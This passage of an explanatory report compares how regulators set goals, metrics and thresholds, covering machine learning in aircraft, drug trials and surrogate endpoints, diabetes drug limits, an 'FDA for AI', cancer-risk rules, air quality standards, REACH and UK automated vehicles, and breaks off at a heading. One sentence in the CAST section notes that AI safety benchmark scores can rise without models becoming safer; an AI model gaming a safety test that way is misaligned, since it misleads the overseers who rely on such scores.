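For learned components more generally, Christensen and colleagues report that conventional assurance methods have worked only up to level C, the level for major failures, and only in selected applications. An industry standard for machine learning in aircraft was still a draft in October 2026, with publication planned for the end of the year, according to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026). In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says it would at first limit how critical an AI system's function may be,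 and would not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service. Developers could retrain a system on the ground but would have to introduce the new version through a controlled, documented process.

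## Medicines: the question of the trial before its pass mark

Every catastrophic failure condition on an airliner must meet the same limit of one in a billion per flight hour. Drug regulators have no comparable figure. The law states their goals in words, and numerical thresholds come later, usually for one drug or one disease at a time.

### Safe for a particular use

US law set its two main goals for medicines 24 years apart. From 1938, a company had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. In October 1962, Congress also required proof that the drug worked. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a disaster prompted each law. The disaster behind the 1962 law was thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe deformities in thousands of babies outside the United States. The problem with thalidomide was safety, but Senator Estes Kefauver had already held hearings on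 the poor science behind many drugs, and Congress used the opportunity to address effectiveness too.

The 1962 law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug has its claimed effect. *Pfizer Inc v. Richardson*, a court decision reproduced by OpenJurist, shows that the law defines this as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. The definition sets no minimum effect or minimum number of patients. Under the FDA rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Adequate and well-controlled studies*, such a study must separate the drug's effect from other influences, such as natural recovery, the placebo effect and biased observation.

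Safety has no general number either. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) tells the FDA to judge whether a drug is safe under the conditions of use in its proposed labelling. In *United States v. Rutherford* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court noted that the agency generally considers a drug safe when the expected benefit justifies the risk. (Congress treated cancer-causing food additives differently and banned them outright.)

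Suppose a cancer drug kills 2 in 100 patients but saves the lives of 20. A single limit on the risk of death for all drugs would either ban this drug or allow a headache tablet that also kills 2 in 100. The regulator therefore has to know what a drug is for before deciding how much risk is acceptable.

### What exactly the trial should estimate

The clearest official statement that the question comes before the measurement is ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), also known as E9(R1). ICH is an international council that agrees common guidelines for drug regulators and companies. The FDA issued the addendum as its own guidance in *E9(R1) statistical principles for clinical trials* (2021). It holds that trial planning "should proceed in sequence":

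1. Set the objective of the trial.
2. Define the "estimand", the exact effect that the trial should estimate.
3. Design the trial and choose a method of analysis that suits the estimand.
4. Check how far the result depends on the assumptions behind that method.

An estimand specifies the treatments to compare, the patients, the outcome to record for each patient and how to summarise the outcomes for each group. It must also cover events during the trial that change what the outcome means, such as a patient stopping the drug or starting another.

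An invented trial shows how much this last part can matter. A company gives a new painkiller to 200 patients and a placebo to another 200, and counts a patient as a success if their pain has halved after 12 weeks. The drug causes nausea, so 60 patients stop taking it, while 20 stop taking the placebo. These patients switch to an existing painkiller, which works for half of them. Among those who continue, the new drug works for 84 of 140 patients and the placebo for 72 of 180.

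| What counts for patients who stop | Success on drug | Success on placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their pain at 12 weeks, whatever they are taking by then | 114 of 200 (57%) | 82 of 200 (41%) | 16 points |
| Stopping counts as a failure | 84 of 200 (42%) | 72 of 200 (36%) | 6 points |
| The result they would have had if they had continued | 60% | 40% | 20 points |

The last row assumes that the patients who stopped would have done as well as those who continued. If the pass mark is an improvement of 10 percentage points, the drug passes under the first and third definitions but fails under the second, even though the data are the same.

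Each row is the answer to a different question. A health service deciding which painkiller doctors should try first may want the first. A patient who wants to know the chance of getting relief from this drug needs the second. ICH doubts that regulators have much use for the third, because a patient who can't tolerate a drug may be a patient for whom it has failed. But a company that could choose after seeing the data would have good reason to choose the third, so a pass mark of 10 points offers little protection until somebody has fixed the estimand.

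Statisticians used to work largely in the opposite direction. They chose a familiar method of analysis, and readers had to infer from it which question the trial had answered. ICH wants to end this habit, but planners will usually still have to go back and forth between the steps until they have an estimand that matters for the decision and that a trial can estimate reliably. They can therefore drop a question because its answer is too hard to measure, but ICH rejects choosing a question to fit the available data or the usual method.

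Drug manufacturing follows a similar order. Under another ICH guideline, Q8, a company first describes the product it intends to make, including its use, dose and form. It then identifies the properties critical to the product's quality and sets limits or ranges for them. For a migraine tablet that has to work quickly, one critical property would be how fast it dissolves, and the limit might be that 80 percent dissolves within 30 minutes. That limit would make no sense for a tablet designed to release its drug slowly over a day.

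### CAST and the danger of a convenient proxy

In drug research, a "surrogate endpoint" is a proxy for something that patients care about, such as survival. Surrogates make trials shorter and smaller, but one of them failed badly in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST).

Many people have extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and those with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors could count the beats with a portable monitor, and several drugs suppressed them. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), the trial tested the hypothesis that suppressing them would reduce deaths. It enrolled people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour.

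The trial had an unusual design. According to Veeva, a database of clinical trials, doctors first gave patients the drugs openly to find out who responded. Only those who responded were then randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo, without patients or doctors knowing which, so everyone in the comparison had already passed the test on the surrogate.

The researchers stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in April 1989, less than two years after enrolment began. In the final count, reported by NEJM Journal Watch (1991), 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died after an average of ten months (8.3 percent), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5 percent). The irregular heart rhythms that the drugs were supposed to prevent caused 43 deaths in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group. The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, until the researchers stopped that part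 too in 1991 because of excess deaths.

Doctors could hardly have noticed this in their own practices. A doctor with 50 such patients would have seen about four deaths on average if they took the drugs and two if they didn't, and heart patients die for many reasons. Counting milder side effects wouldn't have helped either, because fainting, heart failure and other nonfatal problems were about equally common in both groups.

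Extra heartbeats predicted death, but a surrogate is reliable only if changing it changes the outcome and the drug does not cause the same harm in some other way. AI safety benchmarks have the same weakness once developers train their models to score well on them, because scores can improve without the models becoming safer.

A surrogate can also predict one harm well and another poorly. Diabetes drugs reach the market mainly because they lower HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months. The evidence for this surrogate is much better than it was for extra heartbeats, because large trials found that lowering HbA1c reduces damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves. But HbA1c proved less reliable for heart disease, which causes most early deaths among people with diabetes.

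### Two limits for diabetes drugs

FDA (2018) lists the findings that caused alarm. In 2005, researchers pooled five trials of muraglitazar and found that 35 of 2,374 patients taking it had died or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 9 of 1,351 others. Two years later, an analysis of 42 trials suggested that rosiglitazone, which was already in use, increased heart attacks by 43 percent. In 2008, the ACCORD trial reported that intensive treatment lowered blood sugar, the surrogate, more than standard treatment did, but that more patients died (257 compared with 203).

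In December 2008, the agency responded by asking companies to show that a new drug for type 2 diabetes does not cause an "unacceptable increase in cardiovascular risk" (FDA, *Diabetes Mellitus*, 2008). HbA1c remained the measure of effectiveness. For safety, the FDA added the risk ratio, which is the rate of cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes on the drug divided by the rate in a comparison group. The FDA applied its thresholds to the upper end of the ratio's 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the highest ratio consistent with the data.

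| Upper confidence limit | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or more | The company needs more data, if necessary from a large new trial, before it applies for approval |
| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | The FDA may approve the drug if its benefits outweigh its risks, but generally requires a further trial after approval |
| Below 1.3 | The company generally needs no further cardiovascular trial |

A limit of 1.8 therefore didn't mean that the FDA would accept an 80 percent increase in risk. The agency warned that an estimated ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even with an upper limit below 1.8. The thresholds mostly determined how much evidence a company had to collect. If the drug truly has no effect on cardiovascular risk, and the two groups are equal in size, a trial has a 90 percent chance of meeting a limit M when the number of cardiovascular events in both groups together is about:

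d = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)<sup>2</sup> / (ln M)<sup>2</sup>

The 1.96 comes from the 95 percent confidence interval and the 1.28 from the 90 percent chance of passing. A limit of 1.8 requires about 122 events, and a limit of 1.3 requires about 611. Semaglutide's pre-approval trial therefore had to continue until at least 122 events had occurred.

The guidance doesn't derive either number. Most members of an advisory committee that met in July 2008 had considered an upper limit between 1.2 and 1.4 reasonable, and the final value of 1.3 falls in that range. The looser limit let patients have a drug years earlier, with substantial remaining uncertainty resolved while they were taking it. If 20 in 1,000 patients have a cardiovascular event each year without the drug, a true ratio of 1.8 would mean 16 more events per 1,000 a year, and a ratio of 1.3 would mean 6 more.

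Companies had to run much larger trials as a result. The studies submitted for saxagliptin, liraglutide and alogliptin before the guidance contained 40, 38 and 18 cardiovascular events. If the 18 events were split evenly between two equal groups, the upper limit would be about 2.5, so the data could not have ruled out a doubling of the risk. The later trials of the same drugs recorded 1,222, 1,302 and 621 events. The saxagliptin trial alone enrolled 16,492 patients.

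By October 2018, companies had completed eight such trials, and none found an increase in the cardiovascular events that the thresholds covered. Some found fewer events on the drug. *Impact of Regulatory Guidance on Evaluating Cardiovascular Risk of New Glucose-Lowering Therapies* (Sharma, Pagidipati and colleagues, 2020) reports that this led to the first approvals of glucose-lowering drugs for cardiovascular protection.

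The trials also revealed harms outside the main metric, which counted cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes. Granger and Sharma (2020), in a talk on the same paper, reported a 27 percent higher risk of heart failure with saxagliptin and almost twice the risk of amputation with canagliflozin. A drug could cause either harm and still meet the 1.3 limit. The researchers noticed these harms only because they had recorded more than they needed for the metric.

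### Why the FDA withdrew the limits

In 2018 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether every new diabetes drug should still have to rule out an unacceptable increase in cardiovascular risk, even if earlier trials gave no sign of one. FDA's *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019) record a vote of 10 to 9 in favour. The members could not agree on the two limits, though many supported a single limit before approval, such as 1.5. Sharma and colleagues report that another group of experts wanted to keep only the 1.3 limit. After a decade of trials, some with more than ten thousand patients, specialists still disagreed about the limit because the trials had measured the risk of particular drugs, not how much risk patients should accept.

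In March 2020, the FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance and proposed a replacement, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020). The draft sets no general limit on the risk ratio but calls for at least 4,000 patient-years of experience with a drug in late-stage trials, including 1,500 patients who take it for at least a year and 500 for at least two. The trials should also include minimum numbers of older patients and patients with heart or kidney disease. If a drug raises a concern, the FDA may still ask the company to collect enough events to rule out a meaningful risk.

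The new thresholds apply to the amount of evidence instead of the risk, but they still imply a level of risk that a trial could miss. Suppose 1 percent of patients have a cardiovascular event each year, and the comparison group is as large as the drug group. Each group would have about 40 events in 4,000 patient-years, and if the drug had no effect, the upper confidence limit would be about 1.55. That is between the two old limits, although the draft doesn't mention this figure.

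The FDA cited the reassuring trial results as a reason for the change. Those results are good evidence about the drugs that companies tested, but weaker evidence that the limits were unnecessary, because a company that expected its drug to fail could have abandoned it before running an expensive trial. The 2008 rule produced the data that made the reversal possible. The FDA started with a goal, then chose a metric and provisional thresholds together, and reconsidered the thresholds once it had measurements.

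### An FDA for AI

At a congressional hearing in 2023, the scientist Gary Marcus called for an "FDA-like regulatory regime for AI", and others have proposed licences for developing or releasing the most capable models. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) identifies two features that such proposals borrow from drug regulation. A company has to test its product, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may continue. Companies test more than they otherwise would because they need approval, and the regulator can insist on particular methods because it can refuse an application.

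Drug approval also depends on knowing which product the regulator has approved. A molecule stays the same after approval, so evidence from thousands of patients is all about the same product. But developers and customers can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, and Carpenter and Ezell point out that it is then unclear whether the result is a new product that needs new approval. If it is, the regulator also has to decide how much of the old evidence still applies.

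A general-purpose model has no equivalent of a drug's label either. The FDA can approve a dangerous cancer drug because the label restricts its approved use to people who may benefit enough to justify the danger. The same AI model can help a nurse write a report and a criminal write malware, and no single comparison of benefit and risk covers both uses. Doctors do prescribe drugs for unapproved uses, but they are trained and can lose their licence, whereas most users of an AI model don't need a professional's approval to use it.

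An AI model without a defined use has no obvious trial population. In a drug trial, researchers recruit people with the disease, assign treatment at random and count what happens to them. They mostly know which side effects to look for, such as liver damage, which is familiar and has established tests. A trial of an AI model could compare users with and without access, as human uplift tests do, but the people at risk from a cyberattack may never use the model, and researchers can't randomly expose people to better-equipped criminals to measure the harm.

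The symptom checker is much closer to a drug. It has a defined use, and researchers could randomly assign people to the app or the nurse helpline. They would have to decide in advance how to count patients who ignore the app's advice, just as the painkiller trial had to decide about patients who stopped. But at one death per million consultations, the trial would need about 600 million consultations to collect the 611 deaths required to rule out a 30 percent increase. The regulator would therefore have to use a surrogate such as missed emergencies, and would need evidence that apps which miss fewer emergencies save lives.

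Approval at the point of sale can also come too late. An unapproved drug in a company's laboratory harms few people, but Carpenter and Ezell note that someone could steal an AI model before its release. They raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs as well. At that stage there is no finished model to test, so the regulator would have to base its decision on plans, training compute or results from earlier models.

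A regulator that approved models early could demand more studies after release, but drug companies have a poor record of completing them. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of new drugs approved in 2008, which found that after five years companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. AI companies may update or replace a model several times in that time.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval for frontier AI. The FDA's standards developed over decades along with pharmacology and trial methods, and AI evaluations may improve too. Carpenter and Ezell also discuss approving the companies that put a model to use, as well as its developer. For an app with one purpose, this would give regulators a defined use and a trial population, as with a drug. But the maker of a symptom checker may have only limited access to the general-purpose model inside it,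 and may not be able to test that model as thoroughly as its developer could.

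## Chemicals and air pollution: courts and agencies argue over the sequence

The FDA can approve a dangerous cancer drug because patients may gain more than they lose. But the Delaney Clause, which Congress added to US food law in 1958, bars the agency from approving any food additive "found to induce cancer" in people or animals, however small the risk and whatever the benefits. For a food colouring's other risks, the agency requires only a "reasonable certainty of no harm" and considers how much of it people are likely to eat, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Red Dye No. 3 and the Delaney Clause* (2025).

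### How zero became one in a million

The Delaney Clause is a goal that acts as a threshold of zero. It spared the FDA from estimating cancer risks when nobody could do so reliably. But this threshold became stricter in practice as detection instruments improved. Michigan State University (2021) considers it nearly certain that lawmakers in 1958 weren't thinking of today's ability to detect one part per trillion. Traces that no laboratory could have found then could now trigger the ban, even if people ate no more of the substance than before.

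In 1962 Congress allowed farmers to give livestock a carcinogenic drug if an approved test found no residue in the meat. Whether the meat was legal then depended on how sensitive the test was. The FDA therefore had to decide how much risk was too small to matter before it could decide how small a residue the test must be able to find. In 1973 it proposed a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100 million, which Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan of the National Cancer Institute had suggested in 1961 as a definition of "virtual safety". In 1977 it chose 1 in a million instead, a risk 100 times higher. Both figures were judgements about what counts as negligible.

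If all 340 million Americans faced a 1 in a million lifetime risk of cancer from a residue, the residue would cause about 340 cancers over 70 years, or five a year. Doctors diagnose about two million new cancers in Americans every year. Many safety rules for industrial accidents also use 1 in a million, but per year, which adds up to a risk 70 times as high over a 70-year life.

Researchers cannot observe a risk this small in a laboratory. Even if animals never developed tumours for other reasons, researchers would need about three million tumour-free animals to show with 95 percent confidence that the risk is below 1 in a million. They therefore test high doses and extrapolate to low ones. If 10 percent of rats develop tumours at a daily dose of 10 mg per kilogram of body weight, a straight line from there to zero risk at zero dose gives a risk of 1 in a million at 0.0001 mg per kilogram.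 The true risk at that dose could be far lower, or zero.

Courts did not let agencies read this figure into the Delaney Clause. In 1986 the FDA approved two cosmetic dyes under the matching clause for colourings, after estimating their lifetime cancer risks at no more than 1 in 9 million and 1 in 19 billion. An appeals court overturned both approvals the next year because Congress had made no exception for trivial risks. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lost a similar case over pesticide residues in 1992. Congress removed pesticides from the clause in 1996. Turner (2011) describes the new standard as allowing a cancer risk of at most one in a million from residues in raw and processed food.

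The original rule still applies to other additives. The Food and Drug Law Institute's *Food Additive Reform* describes how the FDA acted against several artificial flavours because the clause required it, while presenting detailed risk assessments to show that they posed no danger to the public. In January 2025 the agency also withdrew its approval of Red Dye No. 3 in food because the dye causes tumours in male rats, although the FDA believes the mechanism doesn't occur in humans. Companies can't easily negotiate away an absolute ban, but it also prevents the regulator from using better evidence.

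### Benzene: is there a significant risk?

In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates US workplaces, also set a limit without first estimating the risk. It cut the limit for benzene, an industrial solvent, from 10 parts per million (ppm) in workplace air to 1 ppm. Benzene causes leukaemia, but most of the evidence came from workers who had breathed much more than 10 ppm, and OSHA did not estimate how many workers would fall ill at that level. It reasoned that nobody had identified a safe level for a carcinogen, so the limit should be as low as industry could feasibly achieve.

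An appeals court struck down the new limit, ruling, in the U.S. Supreme Court's summary, that OSHA had no power to seek "absolutely risk-free workplaces regardless of costs". The Supreme Court affirmed the result in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). The leading opinion, which lacked a majority, left the question of cost open and objected to the order of OSHA's reasoning. OSHA had to find that a significant risk existed before it could ask how far industry was able to reduce exposure. The Washington Legal Foundation (2020), a free-market legal group, calls this first step a "threshold agency finding".

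The opinion did not define "significant", but it gave two examples. A 1 in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly wouldn't be significant, whereas a reasonable person might well consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of death from regularly inhaling petrol vapour significant. The second risk is a million times the first, and the justices left the agency to decide where between them to draw the line. OSHA has since used the 1 in 1,000 illustration as a benchmark for risk over a working life, and it now works as a regulatory threshold.

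The four dissenting justices argued that OSHA couldn't calculate the risk from the evidence it had, and that the ruling made workers bear the consequences of scientific uncertainty. OSHA did later estimate the risk, and in 1987 it adopted the 1 ppm limit again. It calculated that exposure at 10 ppm throughout a 45-year career would cause 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, compared with 10 per 1,000 at 1 ppm.

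Reversing the order therefore delayed the limit by nine years without changing it, but it gave the public a reason for the number and an estimate of the remaining risk. That risk is ten times OSHA's benchmark, which shows that the benchmark is a trigger threshold. It determines when OSHA may regulate, and what industry can achieve then determines how strict the limit is.

### Vinyl chloride: what is safe, before what is affordable

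The vinyl chloride case concerned people who lived near factories. Vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastics, causes a rare liver cancer. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to limit hazardous pollutants to a level that provides "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health". In 1976 the EPA set limits based on what the best available equipment could achieve, and it expected the limits to cut emissions by 95 percent.

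The EPA had estimated that, without controls, the factories caused from fewer than one to 20 cancers a year among 4.6 million neighbours. At the upper estimate, the average neighbour's risk of getting cancer from the factories over 70 years of living there was about 3 in 10,000, which the limits would reduce to about 1.5 in 100,000. The EPA never said whether it considered the remaining risk acceptable, so it had a metric and a threshold but hadn't connected them to the goal.

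The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that the law required zero emissions when no safe level was known. The EPA replied that a zero limit could close an entire industry to remove a risk of unknown size. When a judge asked about a pollutant known to cause harm at 100 ppm, the agency's lawyer said the EPA could set the limit at 99 ppm if anything lower would cost far too much for the benefit.

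The D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1987) rejected both positions and split the decision into two steps. The EPA must first determine which level is safe, considering only the risk to health. "Safe" doesn't mean "risk-free", and the court gave the examples of risks that people accept when they drive or breathe city air. The agency then adds a safety margin, and in setting it may consider cost, technology and scientific uncertainty. The court was sceptical of straight-line extrapolation, because the risk it assigns to very small doses follows from "the rules of arithmetic" and not from evidence about such doses. It thought the EPA should deal with that problem in the second step.

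Both sequences can lead to the same limit, since the EPA may still choose the lowest feasible level in the second step. They differ when the lowest feasible level is dangerous. Putting feasibility first makes 99 ppm legal, whereas putting safety first forces a factory to close if it can't meet the safe level.

The EPA put numbers on the two steps in a 1989 rule on benzene emissions. It would generally treat a lifetime cancer risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 as acceptable for the most exposed person, assumed to spend 70 years at the most polluted spot. For the margin of safety, it would try to bring as many people as possible below about 1 in a million, taking cost into account. For example, a filter that reduced the risk for 50,000 people from 5 in a million to 1 in a million would prevent 0.2 cancers in 70 years, or one every 350 years. If the filter cost $1 million a year, the EPA could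 decide that $350 million per cancer prevented was too much. It could not use cost to justify leaving a neighbour at a risk of 1 in 1,000, because that is above the acceptable level.

Travis (1988) reports that the EPA thought acceptable risk levels under the Clean Air Act were of little use for decisions under other laws. Travis disagreed and proposed levels that regulators could apply more widely, based on the size of the exposed population.

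Congress changed the sequence again in 1990. By 1986, the EPA had listed only eight hazardous air pollutants in 16 years, partly because each listing could lead to a dispute over what was safe. The new law listed 189. It required the EPA to start by mandating the emission cuts that the best-performing factories had already achieved. Within eight years, the EPA then had to check the remaining risk and tighten any rules that did not provide an ample margin of safety. Congress kept the 1989 approach for that check. The EPA thus had to set provisional thresholds based on what was achievable before comparing them with the goal.

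### Four choices in an air quality standard

A different part of the Clean Air Act covers common pollutants such as fine particles. It requires standards "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety", and the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the EPA may not consider cost when it sets them. The agency then chooses an indicator (the substance to measure), an averaging time (such as a day or a year), a form (the statistic that decides whether an area complies) and a level (the number that this statistic may not exceed). In the terms used for other rules, the first three make up the metric, and the level is the threshold.

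The EPA changed the indicator as scientists learned which particles do the most harm. The first standard, in 1971, covered suspended dust of all sizes. In 1987 the EPA switched to particles smaller than 10 micrometres, and in 1997 it added a standard for those smaller than 2.5 micrometres, known as PM2.5, which get deep into the lungs.

The form of a standard can matter as much as its level. The 24-hour standard for PM2.5 has a level of 35 micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³). Suppose a monitor records 80 µg/m³ on three smoky days, 50 on four days, 30 on five days and 7 on the other 353 days of the year.

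| Form | Value to compare with 35 µg/m³ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No day may exceed the level | 80 (highest day) | Fails |
| One day a year may exceed it | 80 (second-highest day) | Fails |
| 99th percentile of days | 50 (fourth-highest day) | Fails |
| 98th percentile of days | 30 (eighth-highest day) | Passes |

The EPA uses the 98th percentile, averaged over three years, so pollution on seven days a year can reach any level without breaking the 24-hour standard. The annual standard limits this because it uses the mean of all days. In the example, the annual mean is 8.4 µg/m³, just under the current limit of 9. If the seven worst days had all reached 500, the mean would have been almost 17.

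The form of the annual standard also affects how strict it is. The standard averages three years, so an area with annual means of 12, 8 and 7 µg/m³ passes. Before a 2012 revision, the limit was 15 µg/m³ and some areas could also average several monitors, so a neighbourhood at 16 could pass because another was at 14. The EPA removed this option, which made the standard stricter for the dirtier neighbourhood whatever the limit. *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling* (Jones, 2026) reports concerns that a common type of monitor reads too high, which could also decide whether some counties comply.

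The law's goal leaves a lot of room for choosing the level. The EPA kept the annual limit at 12 µg/m³ in 2020 and lowered it to 9 in 2024, although the statute had not changed. The D.C. Circuit's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) describes both decisions. In 2020 the agency's scientific advisers disagreed about whether 12 was low enough. The head of the EPA stressed the uncertainty of the studies and noted that the average pollution level across them was 13.5, above the existing limit. For the later decision, the advisers reviewed newer studies and unanimously favoured a lower limit. Most recommended 8 to 10, a minority recommended 10 to 11, and the new head of the EPA chose 9.

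New evidence explains part of the change, but the EPA's leadership had also changed. Neither the law nor the agency had set an acceptable number of deaths from fine particles, so no one could check 12 or 9 against an agreed figure. After another change of government, the EPA reversed its position again in 2025 and asked the court to strike down its own rule. The court refused on 26 June 2026. It also held that the EPA may revise a standard early without the "thorough review" that the law requires every five years, since such a review could delay the response to new science.

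The limit of 9 µg/m³ therefore remains in force, but opponents have asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which leads one group of opponents, says one question is whether the EPA must consider costs and attainability when it chooses to revise a standard early. As of 17 November, Jones knew of no decision on whether the Court would take the case. Meanwhile, the Center for Biological Diversity's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026) reports that a federal court in California has given the EPA until 6 February 2027 to identify the areas that exceed the limit. Cost does enter the process when states plan how to comply.

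### REACH: a ratio below one

The EU's general chemicals law, REACH, leaves most of the calculation to companies. A company that makes or imports at least ten tonnes of a substance a year has to assess the substance's safety. If the substance is hazardous, the company usually also has to show that exposure stays below a "derived no-effect level", the most that people should be exposed to.

To find the level, the company starts with the highest dose that caused no harm in an animal study and divides it by several safety factors. Suppose rats in a 90-day study tolerated 50 mg per kilogram of body weight a day. Guidance from the European Chemicals Agency suggests a factor of 4 for the rat's faster metabolism, 2.5 for other differences between rats and humans, 10 for differences among people, and 2 because the study was much shorter than a lifetime:

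no-effect level = 50 / (4 × 2.5 × 10 × 2) = 0.25 mg per kg per day

The company then estimates how much of the substance people absorb when they use a product and calculates the ratio:

risk characterisation ratio = estimated exposure / no-effect level

At an exposure of 0.1 mg, the ratio is 0.4 and the use is acceptable. At 0.4 mg, it is 1.6, and the company must obtain better data, reduce the exposure (for example by diluting the product) or advise against the use.

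EU lawmakers could set the threshold of 1 before anyone had tested a particular substance because the safety factors contain the judgement about how much protection people need. For workers, the guidance suggests a factor of 5 instead of 10, since the workforce includes no young children and fewer sick people. This doubles the permitted exposure while the threshold stays at 1.

The ratio also depends on how sensitive the underlying study was. "No effect" means that the researchers found none, and a small study can miss a real effect. If a dose harms one animal in ten, then in about one in eight studies with 20 animals at that dose, none will be harmed. A less sensitive study can therefore produce a more lenient limit. The ratio doesn't give the probability of harm, and it covers only one substance at a time. Someone exposed to five chemicals with the same effect, each at a ratio of 0.4, receives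 a combined dose equivalent to twice the acceptable amount of one.

Many carcinogens have no identifiable no-effect level, so the method doesn't work for them. For these substances, the European Chemicals Agency's guidance, though not REACH itself, suggests lifetime cancer risks of 1 in 100,000 for workers and 1 in a million for the public as an indication of what is tolerable. The figure for the public is the same as the American one, but the one for workers is 100 times stricter than OSHA's benchmark.

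### The National Research Council changes its advice

A safety factor of 10 is partly a scientific estimate and partly a decision about how cautious to be. The US National Research Council addressed this mixture in *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983). Critics suspected that agencies adjusted risk estimates to fit decisions they had already made. The Council divided risk assessment into four parts: identifying the hazard, relating dose to harm, estimating exposure, and combining these into a description of the risk. It advised agencies to keep risk assessment clearly distinct from risk management, in which officials weigh the risk against costs and other concerns and decide what to do.

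The Council thought that assessment inevitably involved policy choices. For example, assessors have to decide whether to assume that risk falls in proportion to dose all the way down to zero, and the data are often too limited to show whether it does. The Council wanted agencies to set out such choices beforehand in general guidelines, so that nobody could make them case by case to get a convenient result. It rejected a proposal to move assessors into a separate organisation, because they need to work with the people who use their results.

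*Science and Decisions* (2009) addressed a different problem, assessments that went on for decades. The EPA had been working on trichloroethylene, an industrial solvent, since the 1980s. The Council now recommended that agencies first ask which options they have for reducing a hazard and what they need to know to choose among them, and only then plan the assessment and decide how precise it has to be.

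Suppose a city could either ban a dry-cleaning solvent or require better ventilation. An assessor who spends ten years refining the estimate of the solvent's cancer risk may still be unable to advise the city, because the choice also depends on the risks of the replacement solvent and on how well ventilation works. A regulator deciding whether to delay an AI model or restrict it to vetted users has a similar problem. It needs to know how many attacks each option would prevent, which a hacking benchmark doesn't measure.

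The 2009 report kept the rule that managers must not dictate the results of an assessment. It also recommended that, wherever possible, agencies estimate the probability of harm at each dose, for both cancer and other diseases, instead of relying on a supposedly safe level. Officials could then see how much protection each stricter limit would add.

Starting from the options also has a risk, because agencies may never assess an option that nobody lists at the beginning. A company that makes the solvent would prefer a list without a ban. The Council therefore wanted agencies to involve the affected public and industry from the planning stage, with deadlines so that consultation could not delay the decision indefinitely.

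## Automated vehicles: a standard of driving, then ways to measure it

Car crashes are much easier to count than the cancers a solvent causes, which regulators usually have to estimate by extrapolating from rats. The police have recorded crashes for decades, and a company that runs driverless cars knows how far each one has travelled. Regulators can therefore compare a safety goal for automated driving with what happens on the road. Even so, the standard the British government proposed in 2026 contains no number.

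### Parliament sets the goal

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to prepare a "statement of safety principles" for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. Parliament set two aims for the statement: automated vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and British roads should be safer with them than without them. The statement takes effect only if both Houses of Parliament approve it, and until then the government can't authorise any vehicles under the Act. The Act therefore puts the aims first, then the principles, then decisions about particular vehicles.

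A car can achieve the aim of driving more safely than a careful human without achieving the aim of reducing crashes. Suppose a robotaxi crashes half as often per mile as a careful driver but, because it travels empty between customers, drives three miles for every mile of careful human driving it replaces. The number of crashes then rises by half.

In June 2026 the Department for Transport published *Automated vehicles*, a consultation on a draft statement. The Act allows the standard to be equal to or higher than that of careful and competent drivers, and the department proposed setting it equal. It argued that such drivers are already better than average, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. It also pointed out that nobody had defined a higher standard, and that going beyond the planned international rules could delay cars that would prevent crashes. Some respondents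 to an earlier call for evidence had considered the standard too low.

According to the law firm CMS, the consultation closed on 9 September 2026 with the statement still a draft. The Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026) gives late 2027 as the date for the full regulatory framework.

### Ten behaviours instead of a number

Some people suggested a numerical standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or performance similar to that of the safest few percent. The department gave several reasons for leaving this out. Britain has no large fleet of driverless cars yet, so trials would produce too little data to test a number. Crash rates vary between types of road, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Above all, a car has no collision record when it is authorised, because it hasn't been on the road yet.

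The draft instead lists ten principles, most of which describe how a car should behave. For example, the car should anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, obey traffic laws and respond safely to the emergency services. Examiners can test much of this in simulators, on tracks and on the road. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane keeping. It defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

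The department expects cars that behave this way to be as safe, collectively, as careful and competent drivers. So far, using driving behaviour as a proxy for safety in this way rests on an assumption. A learner who copes with ordinary traffic for the length of a driving test can probably recognise a row of traffic cones, but software that drives just as well in the test may not. The Act provides a later check by requiring the government to report every year on how the whole fleet performs against both aims. The number could therefore be set after the first cars are on the road, once there are data to base it on.

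### The European and UN rules

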